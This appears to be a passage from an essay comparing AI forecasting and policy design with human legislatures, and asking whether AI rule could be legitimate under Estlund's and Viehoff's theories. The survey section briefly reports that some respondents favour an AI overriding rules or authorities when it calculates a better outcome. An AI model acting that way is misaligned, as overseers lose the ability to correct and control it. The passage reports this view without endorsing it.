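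By July 2026 the gap had probably closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Google DeepMind, xAI and Cassi AI. Cassi's top-ranked system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, but the institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

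Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems have even matched superforecasters. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on the market questions, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. After Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had collected the human forecasts in July 2024, from people who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

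The comparison is also indirect. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on one day, and 57 of the market questions they answered have been settled. AI systems have answered thousands of later questions, so the institute compares the two groups by how far each forecaster beats the market price. The superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.0173 on their questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on its questions. Each margin has a 95% confidence interval about 0.034 wide, so the difference between them means little. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't seem to have published results by early December.

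Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems mostly copy market prices, which ForecastBench shows to forecasters. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models, which have no search tools, typically scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. A system that copies prices is of little use to a government, which can look them up without AI and usually has to decide on questions that no market covers.

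Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same new questions as AI bots. The professionals can discuss the questions and see one another's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots. Because the questions are new, the bots can't have read about the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters, because they tested the AI on past events whose outcomes it may already have read about.

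| Contest | Average score of the best bots, as a team, against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero is a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals, for example 41% instead of 50%. The summer score of −0.26 corresponds to 49.9% instead of 50%.

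*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won in spring on 99 shared questions, but by a margin that chance could explain. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that their summer lead could also be due to chance. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin", but newer results soon made that claim out of date. The best individuals are still human, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer. Combining all 274 bots into a team did not help, because the weaker ones lowered its score to −12.08.

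AI forecasters are also much faster and cheaper than human ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville 2026) estimates that a language model can do a week of a skilled forecaster's research in half an hour. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but argued a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people. A legislature could afford AI forecasts for every clause of a bill, which it could never do with a team of superforecasters.

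Legislators have not taken part in any of these contests. But if AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, they very probably forecast better than most members of a parliament, given how poorly Tetlock's experts did. This gives the knowledge tenet some support, but only on questions about what will happen.

### Predicting what a policy would do

To choose a tax schedule that would lower unemployment, a legislature needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if it adopts each schedule. An ordinary forecast, such as that unemployment will reach 6% next year, doesn't compare the schedules. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted in November thought that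 AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but were unwilling to guess whether it was better than an average smart person. A new test should give a clearer answer within months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can reflect a correlation rather than a policy's effect, a problem it shares with futarchy's betting markets. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players run a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one policy and play on many times to measure what the policy caused. They can't do this with a real country, and a forecaster that predicts the effects of policies well in a game may do worse in a real economy.

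Randomised experiments on people offer a more realistic test. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, now an old model, the materials from 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants and asked it to answer as various kinds of Americans would. Its predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so could not have been in its training data. But most of these experiments measured what people said after reading a short text. The predictions were clearly less accurate in a further set of very large studies, some of which tried to change what people did. This limits what the results show about policies such as tax schedules, which work by changing what people do, often over many years.

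Predicting whether a bill will pass is also useful. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called PolicyCast from 1,260 laws, strategies and other policies on AI. They tested language models on 99 bills, 38 of which had passed, and scored each method by averaging the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills it predicted correctly.

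| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Language model reading the bill's text | 80% |
| Simple rule: is it a US federal bill? | 86% |
| Language model also given earlier events | 89% |

So a rule that anyone could apply without reading the bill did better than a language model given the text. One elaborate set-up reached 96%, but its models finished training after most of the bills were decided, so their training data may have included the results.

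PolicyCast also tests predictions of who gains and who loses from a policy. A small model that Le and colleagues trained on older policies scored 0.85 out of 1, while far larger models without that training scored less than 0.7. Having AI systems argue for up to 20 rounds as the affected companies and groups did not consistently improve the predictions. These scores mostly measure agreement with other people's assessments of a policy, and those assessments can be wrong about its effects. The models were also old, and Le and colleagues compared them only with simple rules and with one another, so the results don't show whether they predict better than a legislative aide would.

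### Designing policies

The AI Economist, a 2020 program in which an AI planner sets taxes for simulated workers, is now mainly of historical interest, but it also tested its taxes on people, which many later projects have not done. In simulation, the AI's schedule beat a standard formula from tax economics by at least 16% on a measure that combined equality and productivity. When people recruited online played a version of the simulation for money, the two schedules did about equally well on that measure, though the AI's did better on another that gave more weight to the poor. In its successor, *LLM Economist*, a formula-based search did better than the AI planner even in simulation.

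In DeepMind's "Democratic AI" experiment, Raphael Koster and colleagues (2022) trained a system to share out money in ways that people would vote for. Players in groups of four received unequal numbers of coins and could put some into a common fund, which grew by 60%. The system then divided the fund among them.

Suppose there are only two players. One has 10 coins and puts in 5, the other has 2 coins and puts in both, and the fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. If the fund is divided in proportion to the coins each put in, the richer player gets 8 and the poorer one gets 3.2. If it is divided in proportion to the share of their own money each put in, 50% and 100%, the richer player gets about 3.7 and the poorer one about 7.5. The system worked out a rule close to the second, but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of what they had. Most players preferred its rule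 to an equal split, to the other standard rules, and to the choices of people the researchers had recruited to divide the fund.

This is the most direct evidence that an AI system can beat people at designing a redistribution scheme, as judged by the players' own votes. In a follow-up, Koster and colleagues (2025) trained a system to sustain a shared resource by deciding how much of it to hand out and to whom. The system was more generous when there was plenty, and briefly cut off players who gave nothing back. People contributed more under it than under the standard rules, and the gains were more equal. But players preferred a simpler rule that the researchers wrote, and could explain, after studying what the system did. These games had a handful of players with small sums at stake, whereas a tax system has to satisfy millions of people who can hire accountants, emigrate or campaign against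 it.

AI can also search far more combinations of policies than a committee could discuss. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) started with 31 actions that ordinary people had suggested against political manipulation by AI, such as giving users more control over their newsfeeds. These actions can be combined in about two billion ways. A program searched for combinations that did well on a weighted total of cost, public support and harm prevented. A language model rewrote short stories about manipulation as if the actions were in force, and a model fitted to people's ratings estimated the harm prevented from how much less harmful the new stories seemed. This estimate therefore reflects what people would expect to help. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and want policymakers to use the results only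 as a starting point.

Policymakers must also decide how much to risk. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave five language models and 360 people three standard psychological tests. In one, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet points on the colour of the box. Three of the models earned more than people did, one did about as well and one did worse. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. Two of the three models that beat people bet about 90% of their points at any odds. At six to four, that strategy has an average gain of 18% but a 40% chance of losing about 90% of the points. It scores well over many rounds, but a country that took such a risk with its economy might not recover from a loss.

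### Routine work and simple mistakes

In 2025 the British government tried an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and reported that it found nearly the same themes as officials did. A tool that only matches officials at this task is still useful, because reading the responses takes them a great deal of time.

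AI systems also get simple things wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) described a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers.

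The test did not include human volunteers or election office staff, who also make mistakes, so it can't show that the chatbots were worse than people. It shows that doing well on hard questions doesn't guarantee doing well on easy ones. The best forecasting systems search repeatedly and combine several answers, while a voter usually asks a chatbot once. A ministry that wanted to rely on a system's forecasts would have to test that same system in the way it planned to use it.

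### The missing comparison with a legislature

Nobody seems to have compared an AI system's policy decisions with those of a real legislature by their effects on people. The nearest study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), concerns judges. They used records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City to train a program to predict who would miss court if released before trial. They estimated that following the program's predictions could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by about 40% without increasing missed dates.

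The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing judges who saw similar defendants but differed greatly in strictness. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the program pick the riskiest to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results. This worked because the court had made hundreds of thousands of similar decisions and the researchers could see how released defendants behaved. A parliament passes one tax schedule at a time, for everyone, so nobody sees what the rejected schedule would have done.

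A fairer experiment could use local taxes. Each town council would choose its own tax schedule, and an AI system would choose one for the same town with the same information. A lottery would then decide which took effect. Suppose the AI's schedules raised employment by one percentage point more than the councils' did, while changes in employment varied between towns with a standard deviation of three points. Researchers would need about 280 towns for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to persuade every council to accept the AI's schedule if it was drawn, and then wait years for the results.

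A cheaper test would use randomised trials that governments already plan to run. Before each trial, legislators and an AI system would predict which version of the policy would work best. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already does something similar for political events, publishing forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies before the outcomes are known. With enough trials, researchers could find out whether AI systems are better than legislators at predicting which means will work.

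The researchers would have to choose a measure of success under either design, but they could ask each party on a council for its own weights beforehand and count the AI's schedule as better only if it scored higher under every party's weights. They would also need to allow for the council's schedule having to win a majority, which may require concessions in exchange for votes, while the AI's schedule only has to score well.

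The experiment should also include councils that see the AI system's forecasts before they vote. If these councils did as well as the system alone, its better forecasts would be a reason to share them with councils, but not to take away the councils' vote.

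## Whether rulers chosen for expertise must be acceptable to those they rule

Suppose the experiment with town councils found that the AI system's tax schedules did better by every party's weights, even in towns where the council had seen the system's forecasts before voting. Anyone who concluded that the system should therefore set the towns' taxes would be committing what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer that someone has the right to give orders because they have the right answers.

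In a 2006 exchange with Caplan on the website Cato Unbound, Estlund put the point as a question to the expert: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument for rule by experts needs another premise to connect knowledge with power. One possible premise is that whoever actually knows best may make the laws and enforce them. But then the truth of Catholicism would be enough to give Catholics the right to rule everyone, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was true. Estlund thinks the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics.

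### What counts as acceptable

Estlund proposes a different premise, the qualified acceptability requirement, which says that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He adapted it from John Rawls, who saw it as an extension of religious toleration. Most people think a state should not impose a religion on those who conscientiously reject it, even if the religion is true. Estlund treats claims about who is wise the same way.

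"Qualified" means roughly "reasonable", though Estlund leaves its exact limits open. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), his examples of unqualified objections are that a form of government does not make you king, or that it gives too much power to the fairies. But a mistaken objection can still be qualified. Someone can doubt that the pope has special moral knowledge without being crazy or vicious, so that knowledge could not justify the pope's rule even if he had it.

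This would block epistocracy even if experts exist. Justifying their power requires claiming that they judge better than everyone else, and Estlund thinks that someone with a qualified point of view could reject that claim about any group of experts. The objection counts even if it is wrong and other reasonable people disagree with it.

### What the educated might have in common

The hardest case for Estlund is Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that nobody could reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, other things being equal. His demographic objection is that when only some citizens are well educated, they may also differ from the rest in ways that worsen their political judgement. For example, if racists were more likely than other people to go to university, and stayed racist afterwards, their racism could harm their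 judgement more than their education improved it. The objection does not assume that anyone votes selfishly, since people who sincerely want the best for everyone can share a blind spot.

For example, suppose each educated voter has a 60% chance of being right on seven votes in ten, but a shared bias reduces this to 40% on the other three. Each voter in the population as a whole has a 55% chance of being right on eight votes in ten, and a 45% chance on the other two. An educated voter is then right slightly more often on average, 54% of the time compared with 53%. But if voters' errors are otherwise independent, Condorcet's theorem implies that in a very large electorate the educated majority would be right on about 70% of votes, and the majority of the whole population on about 80%.

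A government could try to correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matched the population by race, class and gender. If someone pointed out a mismatch in religion, the government could fix that too. But the sample might still contain too many people with a bias that nobody can measure, such as hidden sexism, or with a damaging trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund's example of such a trait is sexual frustration, which could make the educated rule like puritans.

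Objections to unknown traits are easy to invent, so Estlund needs a reason to count them. He uses the example of literacy tests, which officials in the American South used to keep black citizens from voting until Congress banned them in 1965. Suppose a state brought the tests back but corrected the results for race, class and gender. Estlund thinks the scheme would still be objectionable, and that the best explanation is that people could reasonably worry about biases nobody has found. He admits that his argument "runs out at this point". This explanation is the weakest step in his argument, because someone could object to the test as unfair or insulting without any theory about how well literate people vote.

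María Pía Méndez has raised the related problem that an informed but homogeneous electorate might not know what less informed citizens want. Gibbons (2022) discusses this problem in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*. Unlike Estlund's objection, Méndez's predicts a specific kind of mistake, so evidence could confirm or refute it.

### Better than chance

Estlund's positive view, epistemic proceduralism, is that citizens who discuss what would be good for everyone and then vote will tend to choose better laws than a lottery would. Qualified people can accept this claim even if nobody may claim to be wiser than anyone else, because it compares procedures, not people. If democracy also does better than any other arrangement that every qualified point of view could accept, the state may enforce its laws, including some that turn out to be mistaken.

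Citizens must also have a duty to obey. Estlund bases this duty on "normative consent", the idea that you are under an authority if you agreed to it or if it would have been wrong to refuse. In *Democratic Authority* he imagines a flight attendant who organises help for injured passengers after a crash. A passenger who refuses to take her orders must still follow them, because it was wrong to refuse. Estlund thinks it would likewise be wrong to refuse consent to a democracy that makes tolerably good decisions.

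None of this requires equal votes. Estlund is not sure he would object to the American rules that give a Rhode Islander more influence over the presidency than a New Yorker. His argument even counts against some popular reasons for giving a group more say. If someone claims that victims of injustice understand justice better than others, a qualified critic can reply that injustice may also have damaged the victims' judgement.

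### Whether democracy passes its own test

The philosopher Yuval Eylon objected that a majority can share a hidden bias just as the educated can. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) answers that equal voting singles nobody out. When graduates get extra votes, everyone else can ask "why them and not me?", but nobody can ask that about a majority whose members each have one vote. He adds that majorities have often helped to end the oppression of minorities, and that people's views about the common good predict their votes better than self-interest does. But he is not sure whether someone could still reasonably doubt that democracy beats random choice.

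Brennan makes the same point in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He accepts the requirement and grants, for the sake of argument, that a voter exam would violate it. But he argues that minimum voting ages violate it too. Reasonable people disagree about whether the line should be 16 or 18, and someone could reasonably suspect adults of a shared bias, such as being willing to leave large public debts to their children. Hardly anyone thinks voting ages are a terrible injustice, and Brennan argues that a good exam would be no worse. In a footnote, Estlund concedes that excluding children is an "important challenge" to his argument. One difference is that nearly every child eventually gets the vote, whereas some adults would never pass the exam.

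Brennan also suggests that his own complaint about incompetent voters is a qualified objection to universal suffrage. If it is, Estlund's requirement rules out democracy along with epistocracy, and perhaps every other government. To avoid that result, we could treat violations of the requirement as more or less serious and choose the system with the least serious ones, as Brennan does. But then we would have to compare systems case by case, and epistocracy's violations might be less serious than democracy's.

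Brennan adds that if Caplan is right about voters' biases, real electorates may do worse than chance. Estlund answers such worries by saying that his theory describes what democracy could be if citizens cared more about the common good, which he thinks they are able to do. This protects the theory but leaves open whether any existing democracy has authority.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) that the requirement does not exclude plural voting. If nobody can reasonably deny that equal voting beats a lottery, it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably deny that voting would still beat a lottery if some people had a second vote. Estlund wrote in 2009 that nobody can publicly claim that rule by the educated does better than random. That is more plausible if only the educated can vote than if everyone can vote and the educated get extra votes, as Mill wanted.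 The requirement stops Mill from claiming that plural voting is better than equal voting, but it equally stops his opponents from claiming that it is worse. Estlund therefore has to rely on the idea that unequal votes need a special justification and equal ones do not.

David Enoch, who is more sympathetic to judging democracy by its consequences, objects that Estlund offers little argument for the requirement and decides case by case which views are qualified, with no general account of the difference. Estlund answers that every argument has to start somewhere, and that people can recognise examples without a theory. Enoch himself thinks it would be bad to subject atheists to the doctrines of the Catholic Church, and he does not need a complete theory of the good to say so. That is a fair reply about clear examples like kings and fairies. But the case against Mill depends on whether worries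 about unknown biases are qualified, which is disputed, and we would need a theory to settle it. Viehoff avoids this problem by asking whether citizens can tell who the experts are, which does not require sorting their views as qualified or unqualified.

### Whether a machine escapes the demographic objection

At first, the objection seems not to apply to an AI system, because giving it power would not raise any citizen above the others, and it has no race, class or religion. It could also ask millions of people what they want, and so avoid the problem Méndez raised.

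But people make AI systems. Language models learn from text to which some groups contributed much more than others, then from ratings of their answers by people whom developers hire, and often from principles that the developers write. Any of these sources could pass on a bias, just as university admissions once gave American graduates the outlook of rich white men. Steingrüber and Baum argue that if an AI system's values coerce people, the main coercer is whoever chose those values. The question "why them and not me?" then applies to the developers.

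Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of giving AI systems values in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). Developers can collect moral judgements from many people, train a model on human ratings of its answers, or give it a written list of principles, known as a constitution. According to a summary by their research group, MINT Research, they conclude that when reasonable people disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the system's answer is correct, or makes that answer politically legitimate.

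Steingrüber and Baum think this misunderstands the methods, which are ways of putting values into a system, not of choosing them. Either experts or an elected assembly could write a constitution. They are right, but somebody still has to choose the values, and choosing them democratically also has problems. Rules such as equal votes rest on moral assumptions that some of the people affected might reasonably reject. If the assembly includes only values everyone can accept, the list may be too short to guide the system.

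The system could also allow for moral uncertainty by giving each moral theory a weight, scoring every policy by each theory, and choosing the policy with the highest weighted total. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that a rule like this might justify experts' choices without a vote. But reasonable people will also disagree about the weights. Steingrüber and Baum also suggest offering people several AI systems with different values, so that nobody has to use one they object to. That could work for personal assistants, but people cannot choose which tax schedule to live under.

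Researchers can test an AI system much more thoroughly than an electorate. They can give it thousands of tax problems, change one detail at a time and retrain it if they find a bias. Such testing addresses worries about known biases, and some worries about hidden ones, better than any sample of graduates could. It can't rule out a bias that nobody has thought to test for, and every copy of the system would share that bias. So if Estlund is right that worries about such biases count against literate voters, they count against AI systems too.

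*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises the further problem that people may be unable to follow a superintelligent system's reasoning. This is a serious objection on Rawls's view, which requires governments to justify their use of power with reasons that all citizens can assess. On Estlund's view, citizens need an acceptable justification for giving the system power, but they don't need to be able to follow each decision. The system's record could in principle provide that justification. Brennan notes that no reasonable person could object to a voter exam if there were indisputable evidence that it identified competent voters. There might someday be evidence like that for an AI system's forecasts, but it is much harder to imagine for its value judgements.

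The requirement leaves more room for limited uses of AI. Estlund does not object to judges and appointed officials having more power than other citizens. If a legislature lets an AI system set tax rates and can take that power back, it can defend the arrangement by pointing to the vote that created it. It does not need every citizen to agree that the system is wiser than they are. Full AI rule would have no such defence once nobody could reverse the vote that established it.

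### What people say they would accept

In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment in which 572 Germans judged different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, reports that people saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers.

Newer surveys have mostly found the same pattern. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, report a November 2024 survey of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions was 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. For "AI or robots" deciding in politicians' place, it was 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five UK respondents gave that idea the lowest possible score. British graduates were more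 favourable than non-graduates to AI as an assistant but less favourable to AI as a decision-maker. In *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara found that people in both countries were fairly open to AI for routine administration, but less so for decisions that required more discretion.

Americans are also wary of using AI to govern. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults conducted in June 2025. It found that 60% wanted AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and only 27% wanted it to play at least a small role, compared with 74% for weather forecasting.

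A poll that November got a very different result. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a survey of likely voters aged 18 to 39, run with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. In the survey, 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most policy decisions, while 49% were opposed. The Christian Post's *41 percent young adults support giving AI broad govt powers* reports that the sample was 1,496 people and that 55% of the conservatives surveyed were in favour. The poll left out older voters and asked different questions from the June survey, so it does not show that Americans changed their minds in five months.

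People can also think that AI would decide better and still not want it to decide. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, who were younger and more urban than the world's population. About 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 66% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 71% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 50% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and under 4% chose an AI that decides for them.

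People sound keener in their answers to other questions from the same organisation. In CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% said they trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and in *Democracy and AI*, 28% agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. But the first figure may reflect only very low trust in politicians.

### Why popularity would not be enough

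These surveys measure whether people accept AI rule, not whether it meets Estlund's requirement. If 95% of a country welcomed an AI ruler and the other 5% had a reasonable objection, the system would fail the requirement. An unpopular system could still meet it if everyone who opposed the system did so for crazy or vicious reasons.

People can also become more willing to accept a decision when nothing about it has changed. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, describes an experiment in which all 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected people's personal experiences of the policy issues, and an interactive display showed these alongside predicted support for each policy. Using the display made the decisions seem more legitimate to participants. This could help citizens live together after a fair vote, but a government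 could also use a similar tool to make people content with a ruler who had no right to rule.

Surveys are more useful to Estlund's argument when they record people's reasons. In CIP's survey, at least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans are the ones affected by them. That reason is neither crazy nor vicious, so it seems to be a qualified objection. Unlike the demographic objection, it does not depend on doubts about how well the machine decides. A long enough track record might persuade every reasonable person that the ministry's system had no hidden bias, but it would not answer this objection.

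## Whether citizens could tell which decision-maker is better

Estlund's requirement concerns what every reasonable person could accept, whereas Viehoff's objection to epistocracy concerns people as they are, reasonable or not. He argues that even a genuine expert has no authority over people who can't recognise the expert well enough to benefit from obeying. To see why recognition should matter, we need an account of how expertise could give anyone authority.

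### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gives the best account of how expertise could give someone authority. On his service conception, an authority's job is to help people act on reasons they already have, such as reasons to drive safely or to support the poor. Under his normal justification thesis, someone normally has authority over you if you would follow those reasons better by treating their directives as binding than by working out what to do yourself. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, compares this to Plato's argument for expert rule. Raz is a democrat, but he thinks democratic governments have authority only if they tend to make sound decisions.

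An authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons instead of adding to them. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator should consider every reason that bears on it. If the two people then weighed the ruling against those same reasons, they would count the reasons twice.

Raz also limits authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for yourself. Even an expert matchmaker would have no authority to tell you whom to marry. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021), Placani objects that people may be unable to compare these two values, and so unable to know whether an authority is legitimate. For example, a citizen might care both about having a good tax system and about having a say in it, but not know which matters more.

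Stephen Darwall raised a different objection. If a financial expert knows how you should save for retirement, you may be foolish to ignore the advice, but you don't owe the expert obedience. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, reports that Raz accepted this but replied that expertise supports authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination. Drivers, for instance, need someone to decide which side of the road everyone will use. Taxes also need coordination, because one person's payment can't fund a hospital. Peter thinks expertise can help to justify authority in such cases, and that a government which ignores available expertise can lose legitimacy. But she adds that expertise is often limited in politics, where people have good grounds to dispute what experts tell them.

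### Obeying an expert and appointing one

Viehoff separates two claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "epistocracy": that people have a duty to obey experts because they are experts, and that experts should fill offices that people have a duty to obey anyway. Suppose a country needs a single finance minister to coordinate its taxes but appoints the second-best candidate by mistake. Citizens must still obey that minister, and the better candidate has no authority over them.

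Viehoff mainly attacks the first claim. He sees no reason to think that experts deserve obedience as an honour, since people could give them trophies instead. The remaining reason to obey is that it benefits the people who obey. It does this by making up for their poor judgement, but it can't if they are just as bad at identifying the expert. Viehoff's identifiability condition therefore requires that people be able to identify the expert more reliably, and usually quite a bit more reliably, than they can judge the underlying question. The condition concerns ability, so someone who could easily identify the expert but refuses to look is still bound to obey.

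His convergence condition arises because governments make rules for everyone in a territory. Neighbours who use different doctors must still live under the same property laws. An expert therefore has political authority only if most members of the community have reason to obey that same expert.

### How often citizens must choose correctly

Suppose a citizen is right about tax questions 60% of the time and an expert is right 90% of the time. If she defers, she has to choose between the expert and an impostor who is always wrong, and she can't be sure which is which. If she picks the expert with probability p, she will be right 0.9p of the time. That is more than 60% only if p is more than two-thirds, so she must be better at choosing advisers than at judging taxes, as Viehoff's condition requires.

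But impostors are rarely wrong about everything. If the impostor is right 40% of the time, the citizen does better by obeying her chosen adviser when 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) is more than 0.6, which means that p must be more than 40%. Even if she chose her adviser by tossing a coin, she would be right 65% of the time.

| How often the impostor is right | How often the citizen must pick the true expert |
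|---|---|
| 0% | More than 67% |
| 40% | More than 40% |
| 50% | More than 25% |
| 60% | Any chance above zero |

Viehoff's condition is therefore too strong. People who are worse at recognising experts than at judging the question itself can still gain from obeying, because an adviser they mistake for an expert is often right too. His argument requires only that people do better overall by obeying the adviser they would pick than by judging for themselves.

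Viehoff also points out that reliability includes how serious an adviser's mistakes are, which the table leaves out. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and an ordinary mistake is worth 0, but the impostor's mistakes are disasters worth −1. If the impostor is right 40% of the time, obeying him is worth −0.2 on average, and the citizen must pick the true expert more than 73% of the time. In politics, where a bad ruler can ruin a country, the weaker condition can be as hard to meet as the original one.

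### Why a doctor's record is easier to check

Checking an expert's work sometimes takes a different ability from doing it. People who disagree about medicine can still agree that one doctor's patients recover more often than another's, and people can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them.

Viehoff thinks moral expertise has no such separate check. If an adviser concluded last year that a tax was unjust, you can find out whether she was right only by thinking about whether the tax was unjust. He argues that political authorities need this kind of expertise because a law settles what people must do. A doctor on a plane can tell you how to resuscitate someone, but her instructions bind you only because you already ought to save the person's life. By contrast, a law that requires parents to send their children to school does not leave them to decide whether schooling is worth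 the sacrifice.

People may still be able to recognise a moral expert. Viehoff gives the example of someone whose snap judgements you often reject at first but come to share after more thought. You would have good reason to follow her judgement when you had no time to think.

A long record can help too. Suppose the expert and the 40% impostor have answered many yes-or-no questions, and the citizen picks the one she agrees with more often on the questions where they disagree. She picks the expert about 59% of the time after one such disagreement and about 96% of the time after 101, provided that her mistakes are unrelated to one another and to those of the advisers. But moral mistakes are usually related. A citizen who cares too little about inequality will make the same mistake about one tax after another, and a longer record will only make her more confident in an adviser who shares it.

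The convergence condition is harder still to meet. Two citizens with different levels of aversion to inequality (ε = 0.2 and ε = 1) can study the same records and pick different advisers. Even if each picks someone with better judgement than their own, no adviser would have authority over both of them.

Citizens could instead look at how the advisers reach their decisions. Most people can agree that someone is unbiased, but that won't single out one ruler, because many people are unbiased. Special moral insight might single someone out, but people would judge who has it by their own moral views.

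Viehoff also considers a society in which everyone obeys people with some visible mark of authority without knowing why, as small children obey their parents. If the mark happened to indicate expertise, citizens would benefit and would all obey the same ruler. But a mark that brings power attracts people who want power and lack expertise, and citizens who don't know that the mark is supposed to indicate expertise won't notice when it no longer does.

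Viehoff accepts that his argument depends on how much people disagree, and he thinks such disagreement is unlikely to go away. But even a divided society could agree to reject an adviser whose policies led to one of Estlund's primary bads, such as famine.

### What public scores could show about an AI system

People can check an AI system's forecasts much as they can check a doctor's record, but they can't check its value judgements this way. People who disagree about how much unemployment matters can still agree that a system predicted a rate of 5% and the actual rate was 7%.

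This favours giving a system power over means only. Viehoff allows that if a democracy has imposed a duty to limit the spread of a disease, and people can best do so by following the government's chief scientist, the scientist may have authority over them. He doesn't count this as a central case of political authority, because the scientist doesn't decide how important it is to stop the disease. A forecaster working towards a goal chosen by the legislature would be in a similar position.

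Even a public score can mislead. Suppose each year of the finance ministry's ten-year record counts as one test, and a mediocre system has a 60% chance of passing each test. It has about a 5% chance of passing at least nine of the ten. If 20 developers each enter such a system, there is a 61% chance that at least one will do that well by luck. Officials could reduce this risk by scoring hundreds of forecasts for different towns and months, and by keeping the scores of systems that developers later withdraw.

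People also have to believe the scores. Viehoff suggests that climate change denial may succeed partly by destroying the conditions that let the public recognise scientific experts. A party that disliked an AI system's forecasts could attack the official scorekeepers in the same way.

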